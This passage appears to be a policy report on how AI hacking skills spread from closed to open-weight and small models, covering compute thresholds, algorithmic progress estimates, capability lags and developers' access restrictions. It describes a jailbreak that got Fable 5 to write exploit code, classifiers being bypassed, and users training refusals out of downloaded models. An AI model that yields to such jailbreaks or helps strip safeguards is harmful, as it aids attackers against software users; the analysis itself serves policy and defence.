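| Longer attempts | No | No | No | Only if testers allow as much time |

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, and by that measure GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have the same total. The American states count all training compute, which could detect a laboratory's training campaign on the scale of GLM-5.3's if the threshold were set at the right level.

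No threshold on total compute could cover PrivEsc-LLM without also covering a vast amount of ordinary work. A threshold low enough to include the finished model would also include Qwen3 4B before the added training, and nearly every other model of its size. A threshold on the added training alone would have to be set at about 10^20 FLOP, which would cover anyone who rents a few chips for a night.

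The one-third rule has a different weakness. GLM-5.2's licence lets anyone modify the model, so another company could have done what Z.ai did. If the work took less than 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 9.5 trillion tokens of ordinary training, that company would not have counted as the provider of a new model under the rule, even though it had more than tripled the number of working exploits.

Capability tests can detect all four gains, but the result depends on the model, the harness and the time limit together. GLM-5.2 found and exploited half of the web flaws with one harness and nearly all of them with another. A regulator who tested it with the first harness would have measured the harness as much as the model. The better harness was designed after GLM-5.2's weights were public, so a test before release could not have included it, and there was no later training or modification to prompt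 a second test.

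## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Legislators set a compute threshold at a fixed level, but the compute needed for a given capability falls every year as developers find better training methods and data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although data may account for more of it than algorithms do. The faster it happens, the sooner models trained with less compute than the threshold can have the capabilities it was meant to cover.

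### The yearly factor

Suppose the training compute needed for a fixed capability shrinks by a factor g every year. If it starts at C0, then after t years it is:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

The compute needed for a skill that now requires 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, would have to fall a hundredfold to reach 10^23. That takes about 4.2 years if g is 3, 2 years if g is 10, and 1.1 years if g is 60. On Heim and Koessler's price assumptions, the cost would drop from about $7 million to $70,000.

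Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further, and a threshold in FLOP does not reflect that reduction. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites research that found the performance of AI chips per dollar doubling about every two years.

*The Closing Window* reports published estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by a researcher who worked on several of those estimates, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the factor is between 2 and 50. The hundredfold fall would take 6.6 years at the low end of that range and 1.2 years at the high end.

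### Why the estimates differ

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which covers models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only improvements in pre-training. The figure of 60 comes from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures what they could do after all their training. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher measured how fast the least compute used to reach that score fell. The yearly factor ranged from 2 to 30,000 depending on the score, with a weighted average of 57 and a median of 16. Scher's own estimate is 20, with a range of 2 to 200.

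Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. This is the relevant rate for small models. It may well be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that the capability is possible and can train on the outputs of a model that has it. In one of Scher's comparisons, Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and used about a tenth as much training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall roughly 40-fold in a year. However, the newer model costs more to run because it writes much longer answers.

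Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using results from 38 benchmarks, and then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the training method and data. They estimated that b rises by 0.297 a year and that k is 0.168. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year. But they estimated k from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and estimating it from Llama 3.1 alone gives 20.

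The two studies also treat distillation differently. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because the teacher's compute would distort the relationship they wanted to measure. Scher included them, reasoning that developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. Scher's choice seems right for a rule about small models, since someone at home can use any teacher whose weights are public.

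It is also hard to tell when two models have the same capability. Rohin Shah, who worked on the Ho study, raised three objections in the discussion below Scher's analysis, all of them reasons that progress looks faster than it is. Developers of recent models are more likely to have tuned them to benchmarks, test questions leak into training data over time, and newer "reasoning" models do more of their work after training. Even so, Shah agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up. For the year to September 2026, Scher predicted that the compute needed for one high score would fall twentyfold and Shah predicted nearly thirteenfold, a much smaller disagreement than the published range suggests.

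Epoch AI points out that none of the estimates fully captures improvements in post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute they use for it. The estimates also don't measure hacking skill. They give a rough idea of how fast the compute needed for general ability falls, but they are a poor guide to a skill like PrivEsc-LLM's, which more than doubled in post-training.

### Gains that appear only at scale

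An improvement may help a large training run much more than a small one. The 2024 study found that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that gain by training small models with and without the period's main innovations and adding published estimates for those they could not test. Together, these explained a gain of less than a hundredfold at small scale.

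Much of the rest seems to come from the move to the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. The older design needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the training runs of 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. Two changes whose benefit grows with scale account for a factor of about 1,300 in that total. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest model had only 29 million parameters.

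Other experiments found slow progress at small scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared the methods and data of 2019 with those of 2025 in training runs of 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total gain is about 44 times over six years, or less than 2 times per year.

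| Estimate | Yearly factor g | What it covers | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Pre-training, mainly model design | 6.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | Benchmark results, without distilled models | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 | All training, as a best guess | 2 years |
| Scher, median | 16 | Catch-up, with distilled models | 1.7 years |
| Scher, weighted average | 57 | Catch-up, with distilled models | 1.1 years |

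Slow progress at small scale offers little reassurance about the small models people download, because those are far larger than the models in these experiments. Qwen3 4B's original training took at least 8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is thousands of times more than Patel and Han's largest runs and more than the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023. The companies that make today's small models therefore benefit from the large-scale gains, and so does anyone who downloads the weights. The slower rate applies to someone who trains a model from scratch at home, which hardly anyone needs to do.

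A small model's size may still limit what it can learn by practice. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* refers to several studies in which performance under reinforcement learning levelled off far lower for small models than for larger ones, though it calls the evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

### Shrinking models

The model size needed for a given capability has also fallen, and this evidence doesn't depend on estimates of training compute. Puri, a researcher at RAND, collected the scores of more than 5,000 open-weight language models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's results on six benchmarks, which cover skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. The size needed to average 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year. The trend was similar for each benchmark separately.

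The paper appeared in January 2026, but Puri consulted its web sources in May 2025, so the year in question probably ended around then. A score of 35 per cent was modest, since the best model on the leaderboard scored 52 per cent. The benchmarks are now old, and Puri acknowledges that many developers may have overfitted their models to them, which raises scores without making the models more useful.

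A tenfold fall in model size doesn't necessarily cut training compute tenfold, because a developer who trains the smaller model on ten times as much text uses as much compute as before. Users benefit most clearly, since they need about a tenth of the memory to run the model.

### Distillation and the need for a teacher

Distillation is probably the main way small models acquire skills that larger ones have. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute.

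Part of the compute saving from distillation arises because people usually count only the student's compute, although the student could not exist without the teacher. According to Epoch AI, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities, but it doesn't let a developer with the same budget go beyond the best models.

Because a specialised skill needs a teacher, the compute required to train it probably falls in steps rather than along the smooth curve of C0 / g^t. Until an available model has the skill, nobody can distil it, and reinforcement learning has few successes to build on. Once a good open-weight teacher exists, the skill can reach a small model very quickly, as it did with PrivEsc-LLM.

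Rules that delay strong teacher models might therefore also delay small specialist models that the rules don't cover. For example, a review that held back a large open-weight model would also hold back the smaller models it could have taught.

The delay would be limited because open-weight teacher models that are already public would remain available, and a student model can slightly outperform its teachers, as CTF-Dojo's best student did.

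Large models may also reduce the compute needed to develop small ones without teaching them directly. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) suggests that if the largest models begin to automate AI research, they will find more efficient training methods, and the compute needed for dangerous capabilities will fall faster. Kembery calls this a "slipstream effect".

### Who reaches a dangerous skill first

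Pilz and colleagues argue that new dangers will usually appear first at the largest developers, even as the compute needed for a given capability falls. They reason that greater efficiency has two effects. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance, while the performance effect lets everyone get more from the same budget, including the developers who were already ahead.

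If g is 10, after two years someone with 10^23 FLOP can do what used to take 10^25, while a developer with 10^25 can do what would have taken 10^27. Pilz and colleagues add that the largest developers have increased their spending faster than everyone else and keep some of their best methods secret. A new capability therefore tends to appear first at a large developer, then spread to companies with moderate budgets, and reach individuals last.

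The evidence on hacking fits this so far, since larger models could already do PrivEsc-LLM's task. If the pattern holds, a compute threshold can give early warning even when it can't keep a skill out of small models, because regulators could learn from large models what small ones will be able to do later.

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious people the "critical period". Governments and companies can use this time to build defences, but only if the developer looks for the capability and tells someone about it. Pilz and colleagues also warn that some capabilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available.

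Pilz and colleagues also describe conditions in which the leaders' advantage shrinks or disappears, such as when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing and everyone else catches up. Parts of hacking probably have a ceiling too. Once a model can reliably take full control of a poorly secured machine, a stronger model gains little.

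A dangerous capability might also appear first in a small specialised model, although Pilz and colleagues expect this to be the exception. Their example is AlphaFold, a protein structure predictor that took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth as much as GPT-3, a general language model from the same year. Finally, when a large developer publishes its model's weights, everyone gets the model's capabilities at once, so there is no critical period for any danger the developer has not already found.

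### Lowering the threshold

Regulators could lower the threshold as fast as the compute requirement falls. If g is 10, the European threshold would have to drop to 10^24 FLOP after one year and 10^23 after two. Since 10^23 FLOP is the Commission's rough minimum for a general-purpose model, the presumption of systemic risk would then cover nearly every such model.

The regulator would also need to know g. If it assumed 3 and the true figure was 10, the threshold would be about 11 times too high after two years. The AI Act contains no formula for updating its compute threshold. Ansari cites a proposal to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically.

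Puri compares the compute used for misuse with that used for ordinary work, which gives an idea of who much lower limits would affect. Training a recommendation engine for online advertising took between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP, and predicting the structures of 559 proteins took between 10^17 and 10^18. One simulated disinformation campaign was modelled on a network of automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum. Running a language model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so on Puri's assumptions about model size and post length, writing the tweets would take roughly 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 FLOP.

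Puri concludes that ordinary work needs more compute than the campaigns. The rough sum above supports this for the recommendation engine and largely supports it for the proteins. It doesn't support it for two smaller jobs, a day of transcribing calls and a day of screening email for phishing, because Puri's own totals for these are at most 10^15 FLOP.

Most of these figures also describe running a model, whereas the legal thresholds count training compute. They are therefore better evidence against tight limits on chip access than against a lower training threshold. AlphaFold is a more useful comparison for training because its whole training run took about as much compute as PrivEsc-LLM's added training. A threshold based on compute alone could not distinguish a model specialized in hacking from a major advance in biology.

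Puri accepts that compute limits still restrain misuse whose harm grows with scale, such as mass surveillance or drone swarms. The harm from a single intrusion by a small model does not depend on scale in this way.

Governments could try to reduce g, the rate at which the compute needed for a given capability falls. *The Closing Window* describes an international regime that would ban training above a set amount of compute and restrict research that makes training more efficient, though it concedes that countries would struggle to verify the research restrictions. Forethought argues that the ban on large runs might hold fairly well even without those restrictions, because many improvements help only in larger runs. Neither measure would do much about small specialist models, because capable base models and teacher models are already public.

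## How long closed models stay ahead of open ones

New hacking skills have usually appeared first in large closed models. Before anyone can use such a skill on a home computer, a large open-weight model has to match the closed one, and then a model small enough for a gaming graphics card has to match the large open one. For hacking, most measurements put the first step at four to seven months. Nobody seems to have measured the second step for hacking, but figures for general ability suggest that the two steps together take about a year. The delay may be much shorter for someone who trains a small model in one narrow skill.

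### From closed models to large open ones

The usual way to measure a capability lag is to test an open-weight model, find the closed model that did about as well, and count the months between their releases.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two open models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The tasks range from problems for people with little security knowledge to problems for experts with more than ten years' experience. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so it lagged by four months. The two models performed similarly at all four levels of difficulty, though only eight tasks were at expert level.

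AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Over ten runs, it got as far on average as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so the lag is just under seven months. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed.

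The gap has not obviously narrowed further since. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Claude Mythos 5 came out in June. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its own service in October and released the weights in November, so the lag is about four months for people who use the service and five for people who run the model themselves.

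The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, also arrived at four months for GLM-5.2, by a different method. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) borrows a formula from the study of school exams:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, so it can put models on one scale even if they took different tests. GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6 on hacking. Overall, it was level with GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025, so it lagged by six months.

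Epoch AI measures hacking skill with an index of about fifteen benchmarks, which it says mostly test how well a model can construct exploits. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the score on this index that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Lyptus Research uses 291 tasks to estimate how long a task can take a human expert before a model's success rate falls to 50%. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, this length reached about three hours for the best closed models in early 2026 and has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trailed by about 5.7 months, or one doubling, so they could handle tasks roughly half as long.

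For general ability, the lag is a little shorter. Epoch AI estimated it at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that, on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

| Measurement | Open model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
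| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new networks | 4 to 5 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking benchmarks on one scale | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of about 15 hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open models | 291 hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General ability | 4 months |
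| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |

By CAISI's figures, hacking skill reaches open models in four months and general ability in six, but by Epoch AI's, hacking skill takes longer. The figures come from different models and tests, so it is hard to say whether hacking skill spreads at a different speed from general ability.

### Why the measurements differ

Some of the disagreement between lag estimates arises because models are released weeks apart. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a model every 51 days on average. A lag measured by matching an open model to a closed one can therefore only change in steps of several weeks. AISI's two estimates for GLM-5.2, four months and seven months, match it to versions of Claude Opus that are one release apart.

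Developers can also train for public tests by building many practice environments that closely mimic a benchmark's tasks, as Cloutier and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, point out. They still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their own mix of benchmarks.

On a private CAISI test in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. The gap was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, where they scored 75.3 and 87.1. The private test may simply be harder, but we would also expect this pattern if developers had trained for the public one. Both of CAISI's current hacking benchmarks are public, so its four-month estimate of the lag may be somewhat too short. Generated environments could shorten the measured lag more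 than the real one.

The effort testers put into each model probably matters more than either of these. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress, more than the whole lag. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, says the team gave the larger budget only to tasks the model had failed, so some of the gain may come from a second attempt.

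AISI did not tune its set-up to open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them, so an attacker who spends longer on the harness might find the lag shorter than four months. CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards for its capability tests. That is the right way to compare skill, but the public versions of those models would refuse some of the same work.

All these lags also start from a closed model's release, though its developer had the model earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable. Counted from the end of training, the lag would be roughly four to seven months longer. A regulator that learned of a new skill when training ended would have about twice as much notice as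 the published figures suggest.

A gap in scores does not convert neatly into a gap in months. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open models since January 2026 were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI finds that the best models gain 14 points a year. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, but Epoch AI reports a lag of four months. Closed models tend to advance in jumps, so an open model can match a fairly recent closed one and still be far behind the newest.

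### The gap in working exploits

The score gap between closed and open models grows as a test gets closer to a working attack. The following results come from Z.ai's own tests of GLM-5.3, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

| Test | GLM-5.3 (open) | Mythos 5 (closed) | Open score as a share of closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduce a known flaw | 84.5% | 83.8% | 101% |
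| ExploitBench: progress towards an exploit | 54.4% | 78.0% | 70% |
| ExploitGym: working exploits in 6 hours | 130 | 247 | 53% |

Axios says the Anthropic model in the first two tests was Fable 5, so there is some doubt about which of the two models Z.ai used. CAISI's results went in the same direction when it tested the older GLM-5.2 against Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April. GLM-5.2 scored 60 per cent as high as Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges (39.3 against 65.6) but only 37 per cent as high on ExploitBench (21.4 against 57.2).

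One explanation is that reproducing a flaw is the easiest of these skills to practise, and Xiaomi's largest model was also strongest at that skill. An exploit needs more correct steps in a row, so a small weakness at each step adds up.

The evidence for a widening gap is weaker when the gap is measured in months. In August, the open model GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2 per cent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months earlier. The GLM-5.3 score comes from Z.ai, but Z.ai's scores seem comparable with CAISI's. Z.ai reported 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3, while CAISI measured 21.4 and 32 per cent. On this benchmark, GLM-5.3 was therefore about four months behind Mythos Preview's level, though closed models had since moved well past it.

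Results on simulated networks support the same conclusion. In July, open models lagged further behind closed ones on the 32-step attack than on short tasks, but in December an open model matched a closed model from June on three harder networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. None of the July networks had active defenders, so the lag on defended networks is unknown.

Open models have also gone from partial progress to complete exploits. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April. They work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in rival open models being seen as dangerous. Epoch AI has no such interest, and its *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into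 working exploits before users had received the updates. It did so for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

### From a server to a gaming card

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are far too large for a home computer. The best-known measurement for small models is Epoch AI's from August 2025, which gave a lag of 6 to 12 months. The figure is an average over several years of models, and it varies with the test:

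- 6.3 months on an index of several benchmarks
- 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge
- 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions
- 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote

The small models lag longest on the test with human voters, which fits Epoch AI's warning that developers tune small models to particular benchmarks. But the small models were catching up on that test, gaining about 125 points a year while the best models gained 80.

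These lags run from the best closed models to small ones, so they include the first step, from closed models to large open ones. Subtracting Epoch AI's October 2025 figure of three months for that step leaves roughly three to nine months for the second.

Epoch AI's more recent scores allow a rough check. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 on the general index in February 2026. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size just fits on a 32-gigabyte card. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached almost the same score in March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 had passed it in April, so the full lag was 10 to 11 months. The much larger open model Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 145.8 in July 2025, three to four months after those closed models and about seven months before Qwen 3.5 Flash.

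This is only one example, and the margin of error on the Qwen 3.5 Flash score (141 to 151) could shift the full lag by several months in either direction. Another model of either size may also have reached the level sooner. Still, the result falls within the 2025 range and is no evidence that small models are catching up faster than before.

One forecast is much slower than the Epoch AI figures. In a 2026 talk, Ahmad Osman predicted that a 32-gigabyte gaming card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months, or late 2027, according to a summary by AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers. Osman called the estimate conservative. The forecast may be slower because GLM-5.2 is much better at long tasks than the large open models of 2025, while the Epoch AI figures come mostly from tests with short questions.

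No comparable measurement exists for hacking. Studies of small models describe what individual models can do, but none tracks progress over time or measures how long after closed models the small ones reach the same scores on the same tests. It is therefore a guess that hacking skill reaches small models as quickly as general ability does, and there are reasons to think it may take longer.

Epoch AI's size limit of about 40 billion parameters assumes that the model keeps only 8,000 tokens of text in context. At 20,000 tokens, the text takes up about 15 gigabytes of memory instead of 6.6, and by the same calculation the largest model that fits in memory has about 25 billion parameters. A hacking agent reads much more text than a model answering a science question. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt even on its short tasks. A harness can summarise or discard earlier steps, and some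 newer designs need less memory per token, but the small model still has to work with less context than a large one on a server.

### Adding the two steps

It would be easy to add AISI's 4 to 7 months to Epoch AI's 6 to 12 and get 10 to 19 months. That counts the first step twice. Using the second step on its own gives a shorter total:

| Case | Closed to large open | Large open to one gaming card | Total |
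|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 months | 3 months | 7 months |
| Middle | 5 to 6 months | 7 months | About a year |
| Slow | 7 months | 9 months | 16 months |
| With Osman's forecast | 4 to 7 months | 18 months | 22 to 25 months |

The middle case is a reasonable working estimate of how long a new hacking skill takes to reach models that run on a single consumer graphics card, if nobody trains a small model specifically for that skill. The slow case seems more likely for skills that involve long chains of steps, given the problems of memory and context. All four cases start from a closed model's public announcement, so the developer's head start is longer.

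For building complete exploits, the first step is already complete. GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, about four months after Mythos Preview. According to Axios, Z.ai at first planned to give access only to selected security partners. By mid-September, however, CAISI was assessing GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model. If the second step takes three to nine months, a model that runs on a gaming card would reach a similar level between November 2026 and May 2027. On Osman's timescale, that would happen in early 2028.

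The start of that range looks too early, because the small models in García-Carrasco and colleagues' November tests often failed even to trigger a flaw they had found.

### A shortcut for one skill

The second step takes months because a small general-purpose model has to improve at everything, so someone who wants only one skill can skip most of the wait. PrivEsc-LLM's two training stages together took about 13 hours, once the practice tasks existed and an open-weight teacher had solved them. For a skill like that, the second step takes only as long as writing the generators and collecting the teacher's successes, perhaps a few weeks. The total lag is then little more than the first step, or four to seven months.

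Targeted training can shorten the first step too. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, and post-training alone more than doubled the model's score on ExploitBench. A company that focuses its training on hacking may catch up in that skill well before its models catch up in general.

A new skill might not spread this quickly, because PrivEsc-LLM learned well-documented techniques from a teacher that almost never failed. GLM-5.3 would be a much less productive teacher of exploit building, since it solved only 15 per cent of ExploitGym's tasks in six hours each. That is still 130 tasks, and CTF-Dojo's best student learned from successes on 274 much easier ones. But a small model may not be able to follow attempts that run for hours, and it may lack the background knowledge, as PrivEsc-LLM seemed to on the withheld family.

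The lag will therefore probably vary widely between skills. Models that run on home computers could learn a routine step with a clear verifier within weeks of the first open-weight model that does it well. Finding and exploiting a new flaw in a large, unfamiliar program will probably have to wait for better small base models. Based on the figures for general ability, that would be about a year after the first closed model can do it, and possibly two.

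## Restricting access to the most capable models

As long as only closed models have a new hacking skill, their developers can decide who uses it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reserved their most capable hacking models for vetted security professionals, hoping that defenders would fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. This gave some defenders several months, although many open-source projects couldn't repair their software that quickly. The policy does little to restrict small models trained in generated environments, because they can learn from open-weight teachers.

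### What a developer can control

Individuals who verify their identity through OpenAI's vetted-user programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, receive versions of ordinary models that refuse fewer security requests. Those who provide more evidence that they are defenders can apply for higher tiers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

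For users who aren't trusted partners, developers rely heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block anything that looks dangerous. A classifier that blocks only clearly harmful requests will miss some harmful ones, so Anthropic also blocks many requests that are probably innocent (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It made this "safety margin" unusually wide for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. Only trusted partners could use Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards.

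Developers also monitor use. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. OpenAI may limit its more permissive models for customers whose use it can't see, such as those whose agreements bar it from storing any of their data.

A newer method gives people a model's results without letting them instruct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws or a suggested repair, but the customer cannot ask it for an exploit.

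Finally, a developer can switch the model off. All these controls run on computers that the developer or its partners operate, so someone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out.

Safeguards are imperfect even on a hosted model. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, techniques for getting past its safeguards. It has proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack takes and how easily someone could find the technique. By the first criterion, a given jailbreak becomes less serious as open-weight models improve.

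### The limited releases of spring 2026

In March, AI still found flaws much more easily than it exploited them. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. The team then had it try to exploit these flaws in several hundred test runs, which cost about $4,000. It succeeded in two cases, on a test version of the browser without some of its normal protections. The team, most of whom work at Anthropic, concluded that defenders had the advantage but probably wouldn't keep it very long.

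A month later, Anthropic had a model that was good at both, Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April it announced that it would not release the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to large technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

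OpenAI gave access to far more people. A week after Glasswing began, it said it was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model with extra security training and fewer refusals, though OpenAI at first limited it to a small group of vetted companies and researchers. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that in June OpenAI began to let approved security companies build its models into products for their customers.

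Under both approaches, a private company judges who counts as a defender. OpenAI tries to reduce its own discretion with automated identity checks and objective criteria. Anthropic's choices were more personal, at least early on. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying the company for two months to get Mythos Preview. Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach in October, when it opened a three-tier programme that security teams can apply to and moved the Glasswing members into it.

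### The export directive of 12 June

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

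Anthropic received the letter on a Friday afternoon and switched off both models for everyone, because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objects that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the evidence was a single narrow jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reports that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the order was unnecessary, but Amazon or the government could easily check these claims.

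On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to go back to "certain trusted partners" (Commerce letter, quoted in Fortune, 2026), and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

The episode shows how much control a developer can have over a hosted model. In about a day, Anthropic withdrew a product that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people, which nobody could do with a downloaded model. But a developer that doesn't know who its users are can't choose which ones to cut off, and defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone with a copy of Kimi K2.7 could still do everything in the Amazon report.

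### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai had a harder version of the problem because it planned to release its model's weights publicly. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights until 28 August for safety work. In the meantime, subscribers could use the model through Z.ai's own service, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). But Z.ai restricted the most sensitive exploit functions to vetted security partners and added safeguards against malicious requests, eWeek reports.

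A two-week delay is long enough to test a model and train it to refuse more requests, but users can train those refusals away. The delay is too short to repair much software. Z.ai counted 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and the industry normally gives a project up to 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it.

Little control remained after the release. The Chinese news site iFeng reports that the *GLM-5.3* licence requires a safety review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to sell the model as a service. An individual who downloads it needs no review, and a criminal would ignore the licence. The model's Hugging Face page has since recorded about 410,000 downloads in one month and 37 versions that store the parameters in fewer bits.

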